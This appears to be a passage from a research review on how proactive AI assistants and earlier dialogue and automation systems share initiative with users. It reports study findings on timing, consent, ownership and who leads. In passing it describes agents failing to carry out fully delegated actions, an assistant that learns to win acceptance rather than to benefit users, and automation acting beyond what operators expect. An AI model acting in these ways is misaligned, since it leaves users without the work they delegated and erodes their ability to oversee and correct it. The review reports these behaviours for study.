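Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that they keep the penalties for missed help and false alarms constant throughout an interaction. They suggest that the penalty for missed help should rise as a deadline approaches, and that the penalty for a false alarm should fall when the user is visibly stuck. A penalty for the gradual loss of the agenda would also have to vary during the interaction, because it would depend on what the assistant had already done.

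### What an assistant could learn from

Fu and colleagues cite research on classification with unequal costs but not Horvitz. This omission fits a complaint Tao An makes in *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), a survey of how always-on assistants time their interventions. An argues that two groups of researchers have worked on the same problem almost without citing each other. Between 1999 and 2017, the first group carefully modeled the cost of interruptions but had no assistant capable of doing much. Since 2024, the second group has had capable agents but has dealt with the cost only piecemeal, for example as false alarms or mental effort. However, several papers from 2026 build directly on Horvitz.

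An's main claim is that nobody has a shared, validated outcome against which to train a general-purpose assistant's timing. He contrasts this with mobile health, where an exercise app can randomly send or withhold a prompt and then count the user's steps to test whether prompts at that moment help.

Researchers do have signals to train on. *Proactive Agent* trained a model to imitate people's decisions to accept or reject suggested tasks, and *ProActor* rewards an agent for acting within time windows that software has marked as suitable. Neither contradicts An, because a label or a time window doesn't establish that the user was better off. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) also warns against treating every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit. An assistant trained to win acceptance could learn to make offers that users accept but may not benefit from, like the one that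 added a chapter on fares to the bus report.

An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalizes assistants for interrupting, and has shown that its scores can distinguish between policies. That would help with timing. To detect a lost agenda, though, a benchmark would also have to assess the whole session, for instance by checking whether the finished report covered the three topics the user began with.

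### A simulated week with a proactive agent

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents a longer test, Proactivity-Gym, with ten scenarios that each cover 7 to 10 simulated days of work or everyday life. A language model plays the user, and what the agent does on one day changes what happens later.

In one scenario, Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should work out that connecting it to Jordan's laptop also requires a £10 cable, and arrange to check the stock the next day. By then Jordan has only 20 minutes free, which isn't enough to both review the purchase and discuss a warranty. Orders close at noon but the warranty can wait, so the agent should bring up the purchase and explicitly postpone the warranty discussion.

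Each scenario comes in three versions, with users who keep different amounts of authority. The "Reviewer" must approve even a saved plan, the "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the "Operator" also lets it place the £160 order. In all three versions, the agent is supposed to anticipate needs and has much of the initiative.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models, each in up to three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions). They ran each of the 23 combinations of model and harness 90 times. They scored the quality of the work, how well the agent handled competing tasks, and whether it prepared, suggested or carried out the work as the user preferred. Language models also rated how much a user would trust the agent.

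Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65 out of 100 for its work. It handled competing tasks correctly in 52 percent of runs and matched the user's preferred level of involvement in 52 percent of tasks. No other model averaged as high as 20 percent on competing tasks. Across all combinations, agents attended to the urgent task in 44 percent of runs but explicitly put off the other in only 11 percent. Agents got no credit if they left the second task for later without saying so, so a low score on competing tasks doesn't always mean that an agent chose the wrong priority.

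The agents also often failed to act when they had permission. In tasks that the user had delegated completely, 77 percent of attempts ended without the agent properly trying to carry out the action. This is partly because some of the smaller models could barely use their tools, but even Claude Opus 5 held back in 46 percent of these tasks. An assistant can therefore be too quick to offer help and still too slow to take actions that the user has told it to take without checking.

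These results come from models with their reasoning switched off. When Oh and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol more reasoning in one harness, its work improved from 50 to 59 points and its handling of competing tasks from 10 to 17 percent, but its match with users' preferred involvement hardly changed. Better reasoning may not be enough for an agent to learn how much a particular person wants it to do.

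The models' trust ratings depended mostly on the quality of the work and little on whether the agent had respected the user's preferences. People reacted differently when Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to read similar scenarios and imagine being the user. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had followed the user's wishes about approval then ignored them, even though its work was correct. When an agent went from ignoring those wishes to following them, trust rose by only 1.27 points.

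The participants also cared about timing. Only 27 percent would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing, while 98 percent would accept help prepared overnight, even if it needed fixing in the morning. The immediate help in that comparison also used resources the current task needed, so the gap isn't due to timing alone. In a fairer comparison, where immediate help took just ten minutes to review and endangered no deadline, 64 percent still preferred the overnight work. One participant who didn't explained that if an agent "takes the wrong direction" during the night, nobody can correct it midway.

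Participants forgave needless questions much more readily than unapproved actions. When the user had asked to approve everything, participants chose an agent that asked first but left something out over one that did the whole job without asking 68 percent of the time. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, they chose an agent that did complete work but asked needlessly over one that acted as instructed but left something out 85 percent of the time. This supports Horvitz's assumption that an unwanted action is usually worse than an unwanted question, though participants only imagined the week they were judging.

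## Experiments with earlier dialogue systems, automation and robots

In the 1990s, researchers observed people using real systems and set in advance how much each system would lead. This let them compare the same task with the person leading and with the machine leading. Most of these systems understood speech poorly and did a single narrow job, so some of the results probably reflect those limits more than the effects of initiative.

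### A repair program with two levels of initiative

The Circuit Fix-It Shop was a spoken-dialogue program that helped people repair an electronic hobby kit. The kit's display was supposed to flash 1 and 7 in turn, and the user had to work out which wire was missing. The program had four modes, which differed in how it responded when the user raised something other than the program's next goal. For example, the user might say that the light was off when the program had stored the fact that the light worked only with the switch up.

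| Mode | Who leads | Response to "the light is off" |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The program, completely | Tells the user to put the switch up |
| Suggestive | The program, though it allows closely related subjects | Asks about the position of the switch |
| Declarative | The user, though the program may mention relevant facts | States that the light is on when the switch is up |
| Passive | The user, completely | Acknowledges the remark |

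*Effects of Variable Initiative on Linguistic Behavior in Human-Computer Spoken Natural Language Dialogue* (Smith and Gordon, 1997) compared the directive and declarative modes. Eight undergraduates came to three sessions over about a week. They practiced on a few problems in directive mode, then spent one session in each mode, with up to ten problems per session. Half used directive mode first. Together they attempted 141 repairs.

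| | Directive | Declarative |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted repairs completed | 88% | 80% |
| Average time per completed repair | 8.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| User's utterances per completed repair | 27.6 | 10.7 |
| Stages of the repair that the user began | 9% | 37% |
| User's utterances that the program misunderstood | 15.0% | 24.7% |

In declarative mode, users skipped discussion of the steps they could do alone. In one conversation, the user added the missing wire and checked the whole circuit without a word, then told the program that the circuit was working. Users began 77 of the 83 testing stages in this mode, but the program began 96 of the 103 diagnosis stages, where users knew least. The program also had conversational control of 86 percent of all utterances under a slightly modified version of the 1990 rules, compared with 98 percent in directive mode. Users could therefore direct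 the repair while the program controlled most of the conversation.

The averages somewhat overstate how much time declarative mode saved. They leave out failed repairs, which were more common in that mode. An experimenter in the room also told users when the program had seriously misheard them, once every 8.5 utterances in declarative mode but only once every 26.5 in directive mode. Still, users said so much less in declarative mode that this extra help is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

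Practice probably mattered, but the experiment can't show how much. Every student had started in directive mode, so nobody took the lead as a complete beginner. Students who were given the lead in the last session finished about a minute and a half faster than those who had it in the middle session. Smith and Gordon advised caution about that difference because each group had four students and times varied widely.

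The program recognized only half of the utterances word for word, and it had more trouble in declarative mode, where the user led, because people spoke in longer sentences. Better recognition would presumably have made that mode more attractive. For present assistants, the narrow task is a more important limitation than the poor recognition. Every repair had the same goal and consisted of adding wires, so no user could end up with a different project. It still seems reasonable to expect that people who know part of a job will work faster if an assistant lets them skip that part, and that they may want the assistant to lead on the rest.

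Users were also less likely to correct the program when it led. After the experimenter told them about a misunderstanding, they tried to correct it 52 percent of the time in declarative mode and 24 percent in directive mode. Smith and Gordon had expected this, because in directive mode the program treated a correction as an interruption and carried on with its own goal. A language model can usually take a correction at any point, so the finding applies mainly to assistants that continue with their own plan regardless of what the user says.

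### Reading email by telephone

ELVIS read people's email to them over the telephone. Marilyn Walker, who had tested the 1990 coding rules with Whittaker, built two versions of it with colleagues at AT&T. The system-initiative version asked one question at a time. A caller who wanted a message from Kim said "Read," then chose to select by sender, then gave the name. The mixed-initiative version announced that it had the mail and waited for a request such as "Read me my messages from Kim." It suggested what to say only if the caller asked for help, fell silent or was hard to understand.

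Walker, Hindle and colleagues, in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (1997), predicted that system initiative would work better on a person's first call and mixed initiative would work better by the third. Twelve people made three calls each, with six people using each version. Mixed initiative took fewer turns, but the program understood callers less well. Overall satisfaction, success and time did not differ reliably between the versions or between earlier and later calls. These results give little support to the prediction, but with so few people and only three short calls each, the study could have detected only a large effect.

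In *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (1998), Walker, Fromer and Narayanan compared the two versions in a larger experiment of 108 conversations and did find a difference.

| | System initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction, from 0 to 33 | 26.6 | 23.7 |
| Callers who thought they had completed the task | 83% | 78% |
| Average length of call | 329 seconds | 289 seconds |
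| Caller's turns | 25.9 | 17.6 |
| How well the program understood, from 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Callers were more satisfied with the version that took longer and asked more of them. To find out why, Walker and colleagues used linear regression, which estimates how much each of several measures contributes to an outcome. Three measures helped to predict satisfaction:

satisfaction ≈ 0.47 × understanding + 0.21 × perceived success − 0.15 × time

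The measures in the regression are standardized, so their weights can be compared directly. How well the program understood a caller had about three times as much weight in predicting satisfaction as how long the call took. Callers who seemed to prefer being led may therefore have mostly liked that the program understood them better. The regression can't prove this, because the version of the program also affected how well it understood callers, and the three measures together explained only 38 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

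The researchers then had ELVIS learn which strategy to use. They scored every conversation with the formula and applied Q-learning, a method that works back from the final score to estimate the value of earlier choices. ELVIS learned to favor system initiative. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) reports the same result from a follow-up with 219 conversations. Walker then tried the learned strategy on six new callers, whose satisfaction averaged 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 during training.

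Not all of this gain can be credited to system initiative. The learned strategy also set how ELVIS read and summarized messages, and the training average included mixed-initiative calls. System-initiative calls had already averaged 28.9 during training. The new callers also spent longer on the phone than the earlier ones.

The two versions of ELVIS differed in guidance as well as initiative. The system-initiative version told callers what they could say, while the mixed-initiative version left them to work it out, so callers may have valued the guidance more than being led. In both versions, the experimenters chose the task and the caller chose the message. The program led only by deciding which question came next, so the experiments tested dialogue initiative but not control over the agenda.

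The preference for system initiative is therefore poor evidence that people want today's assistants to lead. A language model can understand a request for Kim's messages in almost any wording, so it gains much less by asking for one detail at a time. The need for guidance is more likely to remain, because someone facing an empty text box may still not know what the assistant can do. A few examples at the start could meet that need without a follow-up offer after every answer.

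### When the person can change who leads

Callers to TOOT, a program that looked up train times, could change its strategy during a call. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Pan, 1999) describes a caller who asks for a train from Baltimore to Chicago on Saturday at 8 o'clock. TOOT offers to look for trains from Baltimore to Washington on Tuesday at about 11:45. The caller says "Change strategy" and chooses system initiative, so TOOT asks separately for the destination, starting point, day and time. It repeats what it has heard after each answer and gets the request right.

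The caller gave up the dialogue initiative on purpose, much as some learners in Koyuturk and colleagues' study told ChatGPT to ask the questions. Anyone who can choose the strategy also has some control over who leads, since she can hand over the lead and later take it back.

Litman and Pan tested the effect of letting users change the strategy of TOOT, a spoken dialogue system. Each of 20 AT&T summer employees who were new to such systems used it to look up four trains, but only half could change the strategy. Within each half, five people started with system initiative and had to confirm everything TOOT heard, while the other five started with user initiative and no confirmation.

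Callers who could change TOOT's strategy found the right train in 80 percent of calls, compared with 55 percent for those who couldn't. Their average satisfaction was also higher, at 31.6 compared with 26.7 on a scale from 8 to 40. The benefit was clearest among callers who started with user initiative. For them, the option raised the average recognition score from 58 to 76 percent, and willingness to use TOOT regularly from 1.7 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Callers who started with system initiative were about equally willing to use TOOT with or without the option, and the recognition score was slightly lower for those who had it.

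All five callers who started with user initiative and could change the strategy did so at least once, in 11 of their 20 calls. Of the five who started with system initiative and had the same option, three used it, in 6 of 20 calls, and they changed the confirmations more often than the initiative. People mostly stepped in when the program was working badly for them. A person can probably recognize this kind of trouble more easily than the gradual loss of an agenda, because hearing the wrong city makes the problem obvious.

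The exact percentages are uncertain because each of the four groups had only five people. Callers with the option also received a short tutorial advising them to try system initiative if they didn't know what to do or say, so some of the benefit may have come from that advice. The advantage did not depend reliably on which of the four trains people were looking up. Everyone did the same tasks in the same order, so there is also no sign that practice changed the advantage, though four calls are not much practice.

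Much of TOOT's improvement depended on poor speech recognition, so a similar switch might help less in a current assistant. But the basic idea carries over fairly well, because a user can discover during the work that she doesn't like how she and the assistant share the lead, and it helps if she can change this without starting again.

### Systems that change by themselves

TOOT was adaptable, meaning that the person changed how the work was shared. An adaptive system makes the change itself. In automation research, for example, such a system might take over some of an operator's tasks when she seems overloaded and return them later.

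In the 1990s, dialogue systems that adjusted their own level of initiative were mostly still plans. Litman and Pan describe a proposal by van Zanten in which a program would take more of the lead when it could not understand the user, and give some back when the user supplied more information than it had asked for. Nobody had fully built or tested it. Litman and Pan wanted TOOT to adjust itself too, and had begun training software to detect calls with poor recognition. Smith and Gordon suggested that when control of the conversation started to change hands more often, the user might be gaining experience and be ready to lead more. They also mention Curry Guinn, who gave each part of a task to whichever partner was judged more competent at it, but tested the method in simulations between computers.

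The TOOT experiment compared people who could change the system's strategy with people who couldn't. It did not test a system that changed strategy by itself, so it can't show that adaptable systems are better than adaptive ones. Each has a plausible advantage. The user of an adaptive system doesn't have to learn a command or notice that something is wrong. An adaptable system changes only when the user asks, so she is more likely to know who is doing what.

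*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviews accidents and experiments in which pilots lost track of an automatic system's mode. In 1992, a crew approaching Strasbourg tried to program a 3.0-degree descent, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The plane crashed several miles short of the runway. Olson attributes such mistakes partly to displays that fail to attract attention and partly to software that changes modes without a pilot's command.

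An assistant that adjusts how much initiative it takes could cause a milder version of this confusion. Suppose it has been suggesting changes and waiting for the bus-report user's approval, but then judges that she trusts it and starts to edit on its own. If she types "sort out the fares", she may get a rewritten chapter when she expected a list of ideas. This suggests that adaptive assistants should at least announce such a change.

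### Acting with consent and acting unless vetoed

Automation researchers distinguish two ways for a person to keep authority over a machine that proposes actions. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the operator agrees, while under management by exception it acts unless the operator objects. LookOut used management by consent, since it treated silence as a refusal.

Consent seems to protect the person better, but it works only if she notices what is wrong with a proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. Some instructions had incompatible goals, while others were sound but the automatic systems would carry them out inappropriately. The experiment also varied time pressure and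 display design.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when short of time, and so failed to stop the proposed actions. They did worse when the conflict lay in how the system would carry out an instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system, combined with the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

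Olson describes how pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check only the readings that should confirm what they expect, and no longer scan all the instruments. In some aircraft, changing the landing runway also makes the flight computer delete all the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent. Pilots often don't notice, because they have no reason to look. Similarly, if the bus-report user had asked for a chapter on fares, she might check that the revised outline included it and approve the outline without noticing that the night buses were gone.

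People sometimes miss errors even when the relevant information is displayed. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error on it because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent, so their experiment doesn't show whether management by exception would have been worse. Suppose a machine makes 100 flawed proposals, and the operator rejects 40, approves 30 because she misses the flaw, and never gets to the other 30. Then 30 flawed actions would go ahead under consent and 60 under exception. Consent would stop the proposals she never considered, but not the ones whose flaws she missed. It would also delay sound proposals that she didn't get to.

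Management by exception works only if people can veto the automation in time. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya accidentally switched on a mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot was then set to climb while the pilots were trying to land. They did not realize what was causing the trouble, and the autopilot's design did not let them override it by pushing against the controls. The plane stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Olson reports that with automation, pilots generally took fewer wrong actions but failed to step in more often.

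The consent findings are among the most likely to apply to present assistants. The participants already flew the type of aircraft in the experiment, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain the problem, which also had nothing to do with speech recognition. Reviewing a document is a different task from flying a plane, and a writer usually has more time to think, but people who approve an agent's work must also predict what a short description will lead to. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. To get informed consent, an assistant should therefore point out anything it would do beyond the request, which is what the pilots were most likely to miss.

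### Robots that assign the work

People may also be glad to let a machine lead. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay and colleagues (2015) varied who assigned tasks in a small team. The robot assigned all of the work, shared the decisions with a person or left them to the person. Teams were more efficient when the robot made the assignments, and people preferred to give it that authority. People also tended to give themselves a disproportionate amount of the work when their teammates included a robot, which may be a weakness in human scheduling.

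This result doesn't depend on poor speech recognition, since the robot's advantage came from scheduling work efficiently. It may well carry over to assistants that coordinate work whose goal is already settled, such as arranging who checks which chapter of a report and when. It is much weaker evidence about who sets the agenda, because the team's tasks were given in advance. People were handing over the assignment and timing of the work, and the experiment didn't test whether they would accept a robot that changed what the team was building.

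## Experiments that let the person or the language model lead

Experiments with language models avoid the poor speech recognition that limited the ELVIS and TOOT studies, but most still decide in advance whether the person or the model leads. Either the person develops the work with the model's help, or the model develops it and the person edits. In the largest of these comparisons, ideas improved both when the model led and when it only asked questions. People who answered the model's questions worked harder but felt more strongly that the result was their own.

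### Five ways to develop an idea

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in Britain to invent a new use for a car feature, such as its cameras, lights or speakers. They randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions, four of which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

- In the model-led mode, participants described an idea in at most ten words. The model rewrote it in up to 40 words to make it more original and useful, and participants could edit the result.
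- In the question mode, the model mentioned a fact about the feature and asked what new version of the idea it might inspire. It then did the same with an analogy from another field. Participants wrote their own alternatives, picked the best one and answered questions about details such as who would use it.
- In the suggestion mode, the model wrote three alternative ideas, and later three ways to make the idea more useful. Participants read these and revised their own text.
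- In the plain chat condition, participants used the model however they liked.
- The control group worked without a model.

Maier and colleagues call both the question mode and the suggestion mode human-led. Four experts from a carmaker's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness. To measure diversity, the researchers used numerical representations of meaning, like those Zhu and colleagues used, to calculate how far each idea was from the average of the other ideas in its condition. Participants rated their mental effort and how much they felt the idea was their own (perceived ownership).

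| Condition | Quality, 1 to 7 | Diversity | Ownership, 1 to 7 | Mental effort, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-led mode | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Question mode | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestion mode | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Plain chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No assistance | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

The researchers compared conditions using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Quality was higher in the model-led mode (*d* = 0.55) and the question mode (*d* = 0.36) than with no assistance. Suggestions and plain chat made no reliable difference to quality. Compared with the model-led mode, the question mode led to more diverse ideas (*d* = 0.76) and a stronger sense of ownership (*d* = 0.57), but it took more effort (*d* = 0.86).

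People in both the question mode and the model-led mode produced better ideas than people without assistance. Those in the question mode worked about as hard as people without assistance, while those in the model-led mode put in less effort. Ideas from the model-led mode scored slightly higher on average than those from the question mode, but the researchers did not test whether that difference was reliable.

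People who used the question mode kept most of their sense of ownership, though people who worked alone gave higher ratings (6.11 compared with 5.71). Maier and colleagues describe this result as preserved ownership. Effort doesn't seem to be the main reason for these differences, since it accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in ownership.

Participants felt the least ownership in plain chat, where they were free to lead. They could ask the model for a complete idea and paste it in, so a person can lead and still contribute very little. Perceived ownership is therefore a poor measure of who led.

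### Accepting the model's version

The researchers also read 20 conversations from each condition that used a model. In the model-led mode, 90 percent of participants accepted the rewritten idea without adding anything. In the question mode, 60 percent added substantial details of their own, and 40 percent also extended the idea in a new direction. One participant had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After reading in the model's reply that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a personal security system that detects threats.

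The 90 percent figure represents only 18 of 20 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to almost 100 percent. The participants were also paid, spent about eight minutes on the study, and had no reason to care what became of their idea. Someone writing a report under her own name might edit more. But the figure suggests that giving people the option to edit is not enough to make them use it.

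The difference in diversity is partly due to how it was measured. In the model-led mode, one model wrote nearly all the final text, always within 40 words, so the ideas probably resembled each other in style as well as content, and the measure can't fully separate the two.

### Why suggestions did less than questions

People in the suggestion mode put in almost as much effort as people in the question mode, but their ideas were not reliably better than those of the control group. They also did not feel reliably more ownership than people in the model-led mode. In the conversations the researchers read, 25 percent of participants in the suggestion mode added nothing to the model's suggestions, and another 55 percent added only details the model had already supplied.

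Maier and colleagues think that a fully worked-out suggestion fixes people's attention on one solution, while an open question lets them find their own. They add that people may need some expertise to judge a suggestion and fit it into their idea.

The distinction between dialogue initiative and task initiative helps explain the result. In both modes, the model took the dialogue initiative by choosing what to discuss next. In the suggestion mode, it also took much of the task initiative because it made the proposals, and participants mostly decided which parts to keep. In the question mode, participants had to make the proposals. The suggestion mode was "human-led" only in the sense that the person typed the final version.

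### A second experiment with equal word limits

The first experiment applied its ten-word limit only in the model-led mode. The limit was meant to ensure that the model did most of the work of developing ideas, but it may have lowered ownership by itself, because it left participants little room to develop an idea before the model took over.

Maier and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which everyone began with an idea of at most 15 words. They asked 640 people to invent a product under £40 for British university students, and 320 students rated the results. Quality was again higher in the model-led mode (*d* = 0.50) and the question mode (*d* = 0.49) than with no assistance.

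The question mode's advantage over the model-led mode in ownership was also nearly as large as before (*d* = 0.49), so the unequal word limits explain little of that difference. Its advantage in diversity fell by about half (*d* = 0.39). The word limits may have exaggerated that advantage in the first experiment, but the new task could also explain the drop.

Suggestions did better this time, leading to much more diverse ideas than the model-led mode (*d* = 1.04), though they still didn't improve quality. The question mode led to less diverse ideas than plain chat. Maier and colleagues suggest that inventing a product made people think about real needs, so people used the suggestions as inspiration rather than simply adopting them. The effect of each mode on diversity seems to depend on the task.

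The second experiment also had an iterative model-led mode. The model wrote three complete alternatives, and the participant picked one and could edit it. The participant then chose among that idea and two further versions. The model received almost the same instructions for the first alternatives as in the suggestion mode, but in the suggestion mode participants had to write the revision themselves.

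People who wrote their own revisions felt far more ownership than people who picked revisions (*d* = 1.05), and their ideas were more diverse (*d* = 0.79). But picking led to better ideas than no assistance (*d* = 0.39), while writing from suggestions did not.

People also felt less ownership after repeated choices than after a single rewrite. Ownership in the question mode was 1.33 higher than in the iterative mode and 0.49 higher than in the single rewrite. One likely reason is that a rewrite builds on the person's own idea, while picking an alternative can replace it. So an assistant that keeps asking the bus-report user to choose between its proposals may give her many decisions without making her feel that the report is hers.

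The benefits for quality are less certain than the ratings suggest. The student raters also scored how likely they were to buy each product on a seven-point scale. The single-rewrite ideas averaged 2.24, below the 2.34 for ideas developed without assistance, and the question and iterative modes did best, at about 2.5. Maier and colleagues write that the better quality in the single-rewrite mode carried over to buying intentions, but their figures don't support this.

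*LLM Asks, You Write* provides further evidence for having the model ask questions. Each participant tried two ways of writing with a model. In one, the model asked questions and helped with ideas and editing while the person wrote. In the other, the person gave instructions and the model wrote. Participants felt more agency and ownership when they wrote the text themselves, and were more willing to take responsibility for it. Two days later, they also considered its content more authentic.

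The two ways of writing involved a similar mental workload, but Maier and colleagues found that answering questions took more effort than plain chat (*d* = 0.45). The tasks differed, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

### Who gives the instructions

In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person or a model directs the work over 15 rounds. In 20 experiments with 737 people, GPT-5 wrote code for a drawing meant to match a picture of an animal. In each round, a selector kept either the newest drawing or the previous one, and an instructor then described what to change. Other people rated how closely the drawings resembled the picture.

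The first drawings were about equally good whether people or GPT-5 gave the instructions. After that, the drawings improved when people gave the instructions and got worse when GPT-5 did. By the last round, the difference was very large (*d* = 1.49). The drawings also improved when ten people each directed whole series alone, so the human advantage didn't depend on combining several people's ideas.

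Hu and colleagues also separated the two roles.

| Instructor | Selector | Average similarity rating in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance, so GPT-5 could take over the selection, but not the instructions, without a clear loss. Letting a person only choose between GPT-5's versions closed a little more than half of the gap between fully AI-led and fully human-led work.

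The instructor has something close to task initiative, and the selector has something close to authority. These results support the idea that the right to reject bad steps is useful but can't fully replace the ability to propose good ones.

People mostly wrote what to change, in instructions averaging 18 words, while GPT-5 described the picture in detail and averaged 755 words. Limiting GPT-5's instructions to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, so length wasn't the main problem. Showing it the finished drawing instead of the code didn't produce steady improvement either.

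When Hu and colleagues randomly chose whether a person or GPT-5 led each round, the final drawings were better the more rounds people led. But even when people led 75 percent of the rounds, the drawings didn't improve over time. The researchers think a few rounds of AI guidance can push the work in a direction that people can't fully correct later. If this also happens in ordinary projects, a user who lets the assistant lead for a while may find it hard to get the work back on course.

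These results may not generalize far, for two reasons. The models are from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 was already a better instructor than GPT-5 (2.25 compared with 1.68), though its drawings didn't improve over the rounds either. The goal was also fixed, because everyone could see the picture they were copying. The experiment therefore tested who could steer toward a given goal, while the bus-report user's problem was that the goal changed.

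### Help at a time the user sets

Other experiments vary when help arrives instead of who develops the work. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, where the player slides cars out of the way to let a red car leave the board. One group had no help, and another could press a button to have the computer make some moves. People in the third group set a timer before each puzzle, and the computer stepped in whenever they had been idle for that long.

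The help came from a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution, so the experiment did not test language models. But both groups received the same kind of help, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of who initiated the help. Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the computer made. Their bonus was the average amount left per puzzle.

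The button and timer groups made similar progress and used similar amounts of help. The timer group rated the computer somewhat more helpful (5.0 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097). It became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how much progress they had made.

That adjustment is a weak basis for preferring the timer, because having a timer or a button could have affected how much help people used. Adjusting for something the experiment may have changed can create a misleading difference. It is safer to conclude that people did not mind the computer stepping in under a rule they had set themselves.

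Participants' comments support this. One person with the timer said the help "felt like a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely." Some people with the button wanted the computer to notice when they were stuck, while one person with the timer would have preferred a button. In the group without help, people estimated they would need to control more than 80 percent of the moves to feel a sense of accomplishment.

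Much like the callers who could change TOOT's strategy, the timer group gave up some initiative but kept control over when they did so. They couldn't adjust the timer during a puzzle, however, so they had to predict what kind of help they would want.

### Programming assistants that speak first

*Need Help?* (2024) describes a proactive programming assistant that watched what programmers were doing and used simple timing rules to decide when to step in. It waited while they were typing. After five seconds without activity, it could show up to three suggestions, but no more than once every 20 seconds. If the program produced an error, it offered help immediately. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the programmer could open, delete or ask about.

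To decide what the assistant should suggest, the researchers sorted 100 questions that programmers had asked ChatGPT. The largest category, at 19 percent, was brainstorming new functions for a program, and others included finishing incomplete code and finding bugs. A suggested feature can change what the program is for, whereas a suggested bug fix usually serves what the programmer is already trying to do.

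In one experiment, 65 students spent 20 minutes with a proactive assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant. Luo and colleagues, describing this earlier study, report that proactive help could improve both productivity and the users' experience. However, the ordinary assistant could not see the students' code, so some of the benefit may have come from the proactive assistant's extra information rather than its initiative.

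In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) paid more attention to the drawbacks of proactive help for the user. Eighteen programmers each tried three versions of an assistant called Codellaborator. The first answered only when asked. The second could also start conversations and edit the code, usually when the programmer seemed to have finished one part of the work. The third could also attach a conversation to particular lines, and it had its own cursor to show where in the code it was working.

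Proactive help made the programmers more efficient, partly because they needed less time to understand the assistant's responses. But the second version interrupted their work and left them unsure what the assistant was doing. The third version reduced both problems and felt more like working with a partner.

Participants still disagreed about whether they wanted so much help. Many liked being able to concentrate on the overall design, but some felt they no longer understood their own code and worried about maintaining it. The visible cursor made the assistant's work easier to follow, but someone can see every edit without knowing why the program needs it.

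### When the model decides who acts

In all of these experiments, either the researchers or the user set the rules for who would lead. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to the model. A person and a model each controlled a figure in the same maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a particular direction, or let the person move freely. The person could ignore the request.

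GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+ solved almost every maze when they played alone. When their route was at least as short as the person's, they made the first move in 95 to 100 percent of games. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move in about 80 percent. Command R, a much weaker model, didn't involve the person more often when the person's route was shorter.

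The stronger models were fairly good at choosing who should act, but they kept some control even when they chose the person. None of the four models began a game by letting the person move freely. This was reasonable because the model could see the whole maze, while the person could see only the area around their figure. It would be less reasonable in a project where the user knows things that the model doesn't.

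The four people who played also co-wrote the paper, so the results are better evidence about the models than about how ordinary users would respond. The person also had no way to claim a turn, so a model that shares work well under these rules could still be bad at noticing when someone wants to take over.

### Four months of suggested questions

Only one of the completed experiments followed people through a long project. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, 93 computer science students began using a GPT-4 chatbot while building a web application in teams over four months. The researchers randomly gave some teams a plain chatbot and others a chatbot that received extra information about the project and the purpose of the conversation. A third group got a proactive version, which proposed follow-up questions, suggested better wording for students' prompts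 and gave advice.

The analysis of behavior covered 64 students. The proactive version barely changed the length of conversations and didn't make students more frustrated. In the first monthly survey, students rated it as more helpful than the other two versions. The number of replies then fell from 47 to 13, too few to show whether this advantage lasted.

The proactive version's suggested questions may have encouraged students to ask for code instead of explanations. Students had to select the purpose of each conversation when they started it. With the proactive version, they chose code generation in 44 percent of conversations and questions about the programming language in about 12 percent. With the plain version, each accounted for roughly 30 percent.

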